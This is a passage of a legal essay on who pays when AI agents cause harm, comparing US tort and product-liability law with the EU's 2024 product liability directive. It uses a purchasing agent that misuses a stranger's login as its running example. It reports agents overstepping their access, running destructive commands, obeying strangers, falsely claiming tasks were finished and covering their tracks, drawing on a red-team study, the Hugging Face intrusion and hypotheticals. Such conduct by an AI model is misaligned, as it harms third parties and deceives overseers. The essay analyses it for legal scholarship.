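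Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, so a claimant would like to put an AI agent's mistake in that category. But the restaurant received the same software as everyone else, and when the agent used a stranger's login, it was running as the vendor had built it, including whatever randomness the vendor allowed in the model's output. The claimant could argue that using the login departed from the intended design because the vendor never meant the agent to do so. By that reasoning, every error would be a manufacturing defect. A corrupted copy of the model would be a better example of one.

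Most claims over AI agents will concern design, for which American courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, which comes from the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with the cost and drawbacks of a safer one, and the Third Restatement requires the claimant to identify that safer design.

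The outcome can depend on which state's law applies. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's supreme court rejected the Third Restatement's requirement that claimants prove a reasonable alternative design, and kept the consumer-expectations test. California allows either a consumer-expectations test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But California lets juries rely on consumer expectations only where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform, and a vendor would argue that nobody has such experience with AI agents.

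The expectations test seems to favor the butcher. A restaurant owner might expect a purchasing agent to get a quantity wrong now and then, but not to adjust another company's refrigeration. Unlike the risk-utility test, however, the expectations test protects people less when they expect less of a product. If the public comes to assume that agents will try any password they find, that bad reputation will weaken the test's protection.

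That test comes close to negligence. A court deciding whether a reasonable alternative design existed hears much the same evidence as one deciding whether the designer was careless: which risks were foreseeable, what a fix would have cost, and how it would have affected the product's usefulness. But the court judges the product, so the claimant need not find out which team at the vendor overlooked the problem. A reseller that had no part in the design can also be liable. Both differences help a claimant facing a software company, but calling the liability "strict" is misleading because the claim still depends on what was reasonable.

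### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most prominent ruling on a language model as a product concerned a chatbot without an agent's tools. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered claims that Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI, an app that simulates conversations with fictional and real people, in April 2023. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and believed that the characters were real. He was messaging one of them shortly before his death.

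Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier language model. Some of her complaints were about what the characters wrote to her son, and others were about the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stammering. The last allegation treats a chatbot's persona as a design choice.

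The defendants argued that the app was a service. Judge Anne Conway held in May 2025 that it was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which the claimant alleged that Lyft's app had distracted the driver who hit them, and a Florida trial court treated the app as a product. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed the boy, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

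That step is open to challenge, because a lawyer can describe almost any harmful output as the result of a design that allowed it. Expression and design are easier to tell apart for the purchasing agent, because an instruction that raises the temperature of a cold room expresses no idea to anyone. But the false email about the butcher consists of words, and a vendor could cite *Garcia* itself for the rule that product liability does not cover words.

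The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech that its users have a right to receive. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE has a point, since a reader's interest in receiving information does not obviously depend on who or what composed it. However, Conway left open whether the output was protected.

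Conway's ruling, like the one in the Workday case, only decided a motion to dismiss, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The title of a note on the case by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, therefore overstates the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like this one might offer false hope about how such cases will end.

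In January 2026 the defendants in Garcia's suit agreed "in principle" to settle it along with other suits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Duffy counted four other cases in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Congress could settle nationally whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products.

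### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. It makes software a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble names AI systems. Information is still not a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

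A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name, or makes one for their own use. The directive also covers products that a business puts into service without selling them, so a restaurant that built its own purchasing agent might count as the manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds software for his own work, may therefore be wrong to assume in his blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* that the tools only he uses fall outside the rules because he does not put them on the market.

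A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, except that the court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect. That standard need not fall when products perform badly. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

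The court must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. A vendor therefore has a weak defense if it argues that nobody programmed its agent to use the login. Most language models do not change their internal settings in response to each customer, but an agent may save notes and reuse them, and the vendor can replace the underlying model overnight. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. An update that changes the product substantially can make it a new product in law, so the new rules could apply to an agent first sold under the old ones.

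Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect, a defense that seems to suit AI. The vendor could argue that no test would have predicted the agent's visit to this particular cold room. The butcher would answer that the defect was the lack of a check on unfamiliar logins, which anyone could have discovered by leaving a password in a test file. The butcher's description is better because a defect is a feature of the product, not a single thing it does.

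### Proving what went wrong inside the software

Under the directive, claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For an AI agent, that evidence would probably include its log, its standing instructions and the vendor's safety tests. The court can also require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form, which matters when a log contains thousands of tool calls.

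A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage while someone was using the product in a foreseeable way.

Once a claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. A further presumption, aimed at complex technology, applies if a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that the missing element is likely. Under the preamble, which mentions AI specifically, a claimant need not explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

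The last presumption changes more in Europe than it would in the United States, because many European courts ordinarily require a higher degree of probability than "more likely than not", the normal American civil standard. American claimants also already get broad access to the other side's documents before trial. In both respects, the directive brings European claimants closer to the position of American claimants.

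### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law to implement the directive by December 9, 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market or go into service after December 8, and the old directive continues to govern earlier products. The cutoff was first published as December 9, and the European Parliament's summary gives that date, but Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, report that the EU has since corrected it.

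Lanphear and colleagues found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the rules by September. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky says that the German law was officially published on October 27 and that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

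Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to do so if the old statute clearly excludes software.

The national versions of the directive also differ. Finland does not allow the defense based on undiscoverable defects. The Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficulties of proof, and Lanphear and colleagues suspect the directive does not permit this change. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Denmark's draft would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents, while Finland's would limit such orders to how existing evidence is presented.

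### A safer design for the purchasing agent

Under either system, the case over the cold room would depend on what the vendor could have done differently. The butcher's best proposal is a confirmation step before the agent uses a login that the restaurant hasn't assigned to it. The vendor's software would keep a list of the assigned logins and run the check outside the model. If the model produced a tool call that submitted any other login, the software would hold the call and ask the employee to approve it, stating which system the agent was about to enter and what it would do there.

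This design would rarely interrupt the user, because a purchasing agent deals with a limited number of suppliers. An occasional delay is minor compared with $90,000 of spoiled meat. Yao's concern that users approve requests out of habit is a good argument against asking about every step, but a weak one against asking about an unfamiliar password.

The butcher must also show that the step would have prevented the damage. A hurried employee might have approved a request that read only "Sign in to continue?" but would probably have refused one to let the agent change the temperature of the wholesaler's cold room. So the wording of the request is part of the alternative design.

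The vendor would be in a stronger position if its product already had such a step and the restaurant had switched it off. The parties would then dispute whether the vendor should have made the step so easy to switch off. A warning in the manual that the agent may use any login it finds would help the vendor less. Under the Restatement's commentary, a warning generally does not substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available, and the butcher never saw the manual.

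A claim against the developer would be harder. The butcher could argue that the developer should have trained the model to leave other people's passwords alone, but training only makes a model less likely to misuse them, so it would be difficult to prove that a differently trained model would have stopped on this occasion.

### Which losses count

A claimant who proves a defect still recovers nothing if the law does not compensate that type of loss. The table shows how the law would treat each loss in a claim against the vendor, assuming the agent is a defective product.

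| Loss | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant's extra $108,000 bill for crates | No, only contract claims | No |
| The butcher's spoiled goods, $90,000 | Yes | No |
| The café's lost sales, $20,000 | No, in most states | No |
| Damage to the butcher's reputation | Probably not | No |
| A private person's deleted family photographs | Uncertain | Yes |

In the United States, the butcher can recover for the goods because they are property other than the defective product itself. The butcher can do so even though it is a business and never dealt with the vendor. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), for example, Florida's supreme court extended strict liability to bystanders whom a manufacturer could foresee injuring. The butcher can also claim its lost profit on the goods, since that loss follows from damage to its own property.

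The café owned nothing that was damaged, so its $20,000 is pure economic loss. The leading American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the business that had chartered the ship could not use it during repairs. The Supreme Court held that the charterer could not sue the dock in tort, because the propeller belonged to someone else.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), workmen cut the power cable to a factory while metal was melting in its furnace. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that batch. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit on four further batches that it could not start until the power returned. The same careless act caused this loss too, but it did not result from damage to the owner's property.

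Courts defend the rule mainly because so many people could bring claims. One severed cable can cost money to every business in a district, and to their suppliers and customers, so liability could be far out of proportion to the mistake. Businesses can also insure against interruptions or address the risk in their contracts. A few courts make exceptions. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's supreme court let an airline claim for business lost when a chemical leak forced it out of its terminal, because the defendants could foresee harm to that particular neighbor. This exception would do little to help the café, because the vendor had never heard of it.

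The vendor might still end up paying for the café's loss. If the butcher has to compensate the café for the failed delivery, it can try to add that payment to its claim, because the payment results from damage to the butcher's own goods. The restaurant can't recover the cost of its extra crates this way. Under *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime decision that most states have followed in substance, a buyer whose product merely performs badly has to rely on its contract with the seller.

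The butcher does worse in Europe, despite the directive's modern definition of a product. Only natural persons can claim, along with those who take over or represent their claims, such as an insurer that has paid one. A butcher that trades as a company therefore has no claim. A sole trader cannot claim for the meat either, because it was property used exclusively for professional purposes. The European Parliament and Council excluded such property because they wanted to protect people, not businesses. According to the preamble, pure economic loss alone also does not trigger liability.

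National law may fill the gap, because the directive leaves other claims intact. In Germany's fowl pest case of 1968, a farmer's hens died after a vet injected them with contaminated vaccine, and the Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault. A German butcher could try the same argument against the vendor. This would be a negligence claim in which the vendor had to disprove fault, and it would still not cover the café.

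### If the agent deletes someone's personal files

If the login had opened an online storage account, and the agent had deleted an employee's family photographs to make room for its order records, the European position would be reversed. The employee is a natural person, and the directive covers the destruction of data that its owner does not use for professional purposes. The employee could claim the cost of recovering the files, whatever the amount, since the directive abolishes the old €500 threshold for property damage. A free backup would remove most of the loss. National law determines whether the employee receives anything for the sentimental value of permanently lost photographs.

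The limit on professional use is stricter for data than for objects. If the agent ruins a laptop that the employee uses both at home and at work, the damage counts, but the loss of a folder of personal photographs that the employee also uses for work does not. The drafters wanted to prevent too many claims, but many people keep personal and work data in the same account.

In the United States, the employee would first have to persuade a court that photographs stored as data are property that can be damaged. Insurance cases conflict on this. A federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), but a federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data and software were not tangible property. If the employee had bought the agent personally, the vendor's terms might also limit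 its liability. Under the directive, by contrast, a manufacturer cannot restrict an injured person's claim by contract.

### When the only harm is lost money

These limits matter more for AI agents than for most products. An agent with a payment account and an inbox is more likely to buy the wrong thing, agree to a bad deal or send money to a fraudster than to burn people or houses, as a defective heater does. The thousands of euros that the Davos sponsorship cost Sebastian Heyneman were a purely financial loss, and so is the restaurant's bill for crates.

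ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade press, reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login will bear the resulting losses. The directive would not let those customers recover the losses from the vendor. They would have to sue under their contract, whose terms the vendor wrote, or rely on another rule of national law.

Hugging Face could not use the directive either, because it is a company and the machines it rebuilt and the credentials it replaced were professional property. Even a private victim of that intrusion would face an obstacle, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and OpenAI was still testing. The directive suits *Garcia* much better, because it covers death and medically recognized psychological injury, and a commercial chatbot is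 a product on the market.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have narrowed the gap, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 after proposing it in 2022, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Both businesses and consumers could have used it, for any loss that national law compensates. The butcher might have benefited, but the café's claim would still have depended on how its own country treats pure economic loss.

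Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026) also raises this gap in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and the researcher Risto Uuk. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems, and its fines do not go to victims.

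The case for excluding financial losses is also weaker for some of the harm that agents cause. Courts fear an endless chain of claimants, which would include the café. But when an agent sends a person's savings to the wrong account, there is one victim and the log records the amount. Preventing that kind of mistake is also much of what a safe payment agent is for. Under the exclusion, a vendor has a stronger legal reason to stop its agent from damaging a stranger's property than from losing a stranger's money. A legislature could change this by letting such direct victims claim while still excluding the café.

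## Should liability depend on carelessness?

Because product liability does not cover the restaurant, the butcher must usually prove that the restaurant was negligent. Victims who sue a developer may also have to prove that the developer was negligent. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Many legal scholars consider this too lenient and would make developers or deployers pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

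### What the victim has to prove

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm that the law compensates.

Duty is rarely in dispute when someone's own activity damages a stranger's property, so the restaurant owed the butcher a duty of care. Courts are more reluctant to recognize a duty to prevent distress or stop other people from misbehaving. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that their customers have driving licenses. A developer could cite that rule if a criminal used its model to steal, but the rule would help less if the model's own tool calls did the damage while an honest customer was using it.

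Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his test, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the loss it would prevent multiplied by the size of that loss. According to an article in Lawfare, breaking a safety statute or ignoring an industry's own standards is also strong evidence of negligence. But following industry practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hand held the tugs' owner responsible even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A vendor therefore cannot excuse a missing approval step just by showing that its competitors leave it out too.

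### When a surprising action becomes foreseeable

Yao describes the typical accident with an AI agent as one that happens in a way the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. The victim can still sue for negligence, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In the British case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapor exploded and burned him. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that the claim could succeed because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps near children.

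The outcome therefore depends on how specifically a court describes the harm. Hardly anyone would predict that a purchasing agent would change the temperature of a wholesaler's cold room, but it is much easier to predict that an agent will meet an obstacle, use access nobody meant it to have, and damage something belonging to a stranger. By the end of 2026, this had happened publicly at a gym in Melbourne and, on a far larger scale, at Hugging Face.

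Experiments support the same conclusion. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents set up with OpenClaw, the tool used in the Melbourne case. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to a chat server, persistent memory and no restrictions on its tools. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to trick or break them.

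Shapira and colleagues documented eleven cases in which agents failed. Agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and started processes that had no end point. Some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. In the case closest to the cold room, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret that was in an email. The agent shut down an entire email system to get rid of that one message, and never checked that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues leave it to others to decide who was at fault, but they list the candidates: the person who asked, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the tool that allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model.

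The study shows what agents can do, but not how often they do it. The researchers were looking for failures, needed only one example to count a failure, and gave the agents more access than most businesses would. The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge an email. These results help a claimant prove that a kind of harm was foreseeable, but a court deciding whether a precaution was worth its cost also needs to know how likely the harm was.

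What a defendant should have foreseen also depends on its role. A vendor that sells purchasing agents should follow this research and know what an agent may do with a password it finds. A restaurant owner can reasonably know less, unless the vendor gave a warning or the agent had done something similar before. Frontier developers have the weakest excuse for not foreseeing harm because, as Ramakrishnan notes, a California statute already requires them to adopt safety protocols for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

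### The economics of care

Suppose the restaurant's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $90,000 loss like the butcher's, which is an average loss of $1,800 a year. An approval step that takes $1,000 of staff time a year would cut the chance to 0.5% and the average loss to $450. The step would reduce the average loss by $1,350 a year, which is more than it costs, so a restaurant that leaves it out is careless.

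A restaurant that expects to pay for its mistakes will add the step under either rule. Under negligence, spending $1,000 on the step saves it an average of $1,800 in damages. Under strict liability, it pays $1,000 for the step and an average of $450 in damages, but this total of $1,450 is still less than the $1,800 it would pay without the step. Strict liability shifts the remaining $450 in average losses from people like the butcher to the restaurant.

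This affects whether the restaurant uses the agent at all. The standard analysis comes from the economist Steven Shavell, whose 1980 model separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Suppose the agent is worth $300 a year to the restaurant after it has paid for the approval step. Under negligence the restaurant keeps using the agent, because it gains $300 and other people bear the $450 loss, leaving society $150 worse off. Under strict liability the restaurant would pay the $450 itself, so it would stop using the agent.

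In theory, a court could hold that using such an agent at all is careless. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, favors strict liability partly because courts seldom consider whether an activity was worth doing at all. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done.

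Strict liability can also stop a useful activity if part of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose the restaurant's agent also saves suppliers $200 a year by ordering earlier. The agent now produces $500 of value and $450 of remaining harm, but the restaurant receives only $300, so it would still stop using the agent. Ramakrishnan makes this a central argument for negligence, because general-purpose models produce many benefits that their developers cannot charge for. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used accurate information about medicine doses to harm themselves, it would train its model to say too little to everyone else.

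Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block risky answers. Only a subsidy for each useful kind of answer would help, and running it would take great expertise.

That reply works well for chatbots that answer medical questions. It is weaker for an agent that buys food, because the restaurant receives most of the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk. Making someone pay for what an agent does with a stranger's password also gives the developer little reason to withhold information from anyone.

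### Dynamite, tigers and dogs

American law already imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to these two activities.

Under the current Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The purchasing agent meets neither condition, because a 0.5% yearly chance of spoiled food is a far smaller risk than explosives pose, and businesses now commonly use AI agents.

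A developer's riskiest work fits the rule better, since few companies train frontier models or test how well those models can hack. But Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread, which would make this work more common. Courts have also generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A gun shop, for example, is not strictly liable for a shooting. That distinction would not protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. OpenAI could better argue that reasonable care could have made the test safe, for instance by cutting its connection to the internet. That would defeat strict liability, but OpenAI would come close to admitting negligence. A court also might not accept much of Hugging Face's loss as physical harm, because it was the cost of investigating and rebuilding.

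The rules on animals depend partly on what the owner knows. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. Traditionally, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the dog had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, such as a history of biting. Many states have replaced this rule with statutes that make owners pay for a first bite too.

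A deployer that has seen its agent misuse a password is like the owner of a dog that has bitten someone. The comparison is harder to apply when the earlier incident involved another business's agent. Thousands of businesses may run the same model, so an incident at one of them reveals a tendency that all the copies probably share. But a deployer could then argue that the tendency is normal for this kind of agent and that the traditional rule for animals would not apply, just as a farmer can argue that charging is normal for a bull.

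Animal owners also face mainly civil liability. After the Hugging Face incident, the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed treating an AI system's actions as the deploying company's own, including under criminal law. One commenter objected that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose.

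### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use the animal comparison to classify AI systems by how much harm they can do and whether a person or organization controls them and can answer for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, traces the idea to medieval English law, which treated most domesticated dogs as safe, regulated dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated wild foxes and had wolves killed.

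| Class | Danger | Accountable owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which told business owners they could take a share of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that ranks emergency-room patients by urgency |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| Wolf | High | No | A network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

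The restaurant's agent has an owner, and its class depends on what it can access. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. A model classed as a Pomeranian when it only compares prices could therefore become a pit bull if it had a payment account and a stranger's password.

The classification helps identify whom a victim can sue, but it does not settle whether the victim must prove that person was careless. Weinstock says someone bitten by a Pomeranian sues its owner. Some states have dog-bite statutes that let the victim win without proving fault, but there are no equivalent statutes for AI agents.

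It can also be hard to tell an owned agent from a wild one. Farrar describes the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI had set up the agents and identified itself within days. Weinstock's example of a fox, the agent that attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code, reportedly had an operator. In both cases the difficulty was finding the owner or controlling the agent. Weinstock does expect true wolves, for example when agents have created so many layers of other agents that nobody can trace the last of them to a person.

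The most useful part of the proposal may be the collar, which identifies an agent's owner. A bank's website could refuse any agent without one, and a shop could let such agents browse but not buy. If the wholesaler's cold-room system had required a collar, the butcher would at least know whose agent had changed the settings.

### When nobody seems to have been careless

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not notice or prevent it. The victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have protected them, which may be impossible.

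Weil helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which would make the developer of an AI agent liable for injuries to people other than the user if the agent's conduct would have been a tort for a human. The developer would be liable only if neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If a tort rule depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI system had the state of mind it would infer from similar human conduct, unless the developer rebutted that presumption. The bill was before a state Senate committee in June 2025.

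David Vladeck had earlier argued for strict liability in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which deals mainly with self-driving cars. He would make manufacturers pay for accidents that nobody can explain, because the injured person has done nothing wrong, the manufacturer can spread the cost across its customers, and neither side would have to pay experts to search for a cause they may never find. He also thought a predictable rule would be better for innovation than uncertain lawsuits. His argument about spreading costs fits a large developer or vendor better than a single restaurant.

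Ramakrishnan agrees that some victims should not have to show how a developer was careless, but would handle this within negligence law. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from certain accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passerby, who did not have to show what the workers inside had done wrong. Ramakrishnan would allow the same inference when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that clearly violates people's expectations of safety. He would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial harm, such as a customer's losses when an AI sales agent defrauds them.

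Ramakrishnan and Weil would therefore often begin by comparing the agent's conduct with a human wrong. They disagree about whether a developer should escape liability if it can show it was careful, as it would under Ramakrishnan's rule but not under the Rhode Island bill. In the phishing case that difference may be small, because few juries would readily believe that a developer had taken enough care. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer can be negligent for releasing a model at all if the remaining danger is too great, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A court that accepted this would look beyond the narrow precautions that Weil expects courts to consider.

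Causation is a harder problem for negligence, as the earlier figures show. An approval step that cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% prevents three in four accidents, so the butcher can say that it would probably have saved the meat. If the step cut the risk only to 1.2%, it would still prevent an average of $720 of harm a year, and leaving it out would be careless if it cost $500. But it would prevent only 40% of accidents, so no victim could show on these figures alone that it would probably have helped, and the careless restaurant would pay nothing.

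Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove that carelessness caused the harm. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed an overdose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

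In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) finds another precedent in medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped. Many states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery. If courts extended that approach to the approval step, the butcher would receive 40% of $90,000, or $36,000. The restaurant's average liability would then be 2% of $36,000, or $720, which equals the harm that the step would have prevented.

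Herbosch argues that AI agents fit existing tort law better than many scholars assume, and that courts need only targeted changes for very complex systems and for those that bring large benefits to outsiders. Herbosch also separates people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the owner of a self-driving car, from those who have no say, such as a patient who does not know that a hospital is using one. The butcher is in the same position as the patient, because it could not choose the agent, bargain over its safety or switch to a competitor.

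Kevin Frazier argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it is too early to rely heavily on courts. He warns that judges without technical expertise could shape the industry in unintended ways, and that dozens of different state laws would burden small companies most. Weil answers that people don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is for liability to work, because companies pay only for harm that happens. This is true of strict liability, but under negligence a judge or jury still has to decide which precautions were reasonable.

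### When the harm is too large to pay for

Neither rule works well when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The average harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose only its $1 million, so it would pay an average of $100 a year. A $1,000 precaution that removes the whole danger would be a bad investment for the firm.

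Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the better rule in this situation because a careful company can escape liability, while under strict liability it goes bankrupt however careful it was. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm. The chance of disaster is 2% without safety measures, and the developer can choose among three programs to reduce it. The last two columns show the consequences under strict liability.

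| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Program cost plus developer's average payment | Program cost plus average harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive program. Under strict liability, a developer that considered only its own costs would choose the basic one. Under negligence, if courts treated the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because paying $50 million to avoid liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can produce a better result than strict liability here, but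 only if courts require less than the ideal amount of care.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes a different solution, which would let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Courts would add punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been far worse, so that the company pays in advance for a catastrophe it could never pay for afterwards. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

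For the firm with $1 million, this could work only if small accidents that revealed the danger were about 1,000 times as likely as the disaster. The firm needs to pay for another $99,900 of average harm each year. If its agent had a 10% yearly chance of causing such an accident, an award of $999,000 each time would be enough, though it would take nearly everything the firm owns. If the chance were only 1%, the award would have to be $9.99 million, which the firm could not pay.

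Awards of this size would also face constitutional challenges. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. It had upheld a much higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much more harm than it did. But under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most of the people threatened by a catastrophe would be outside it.

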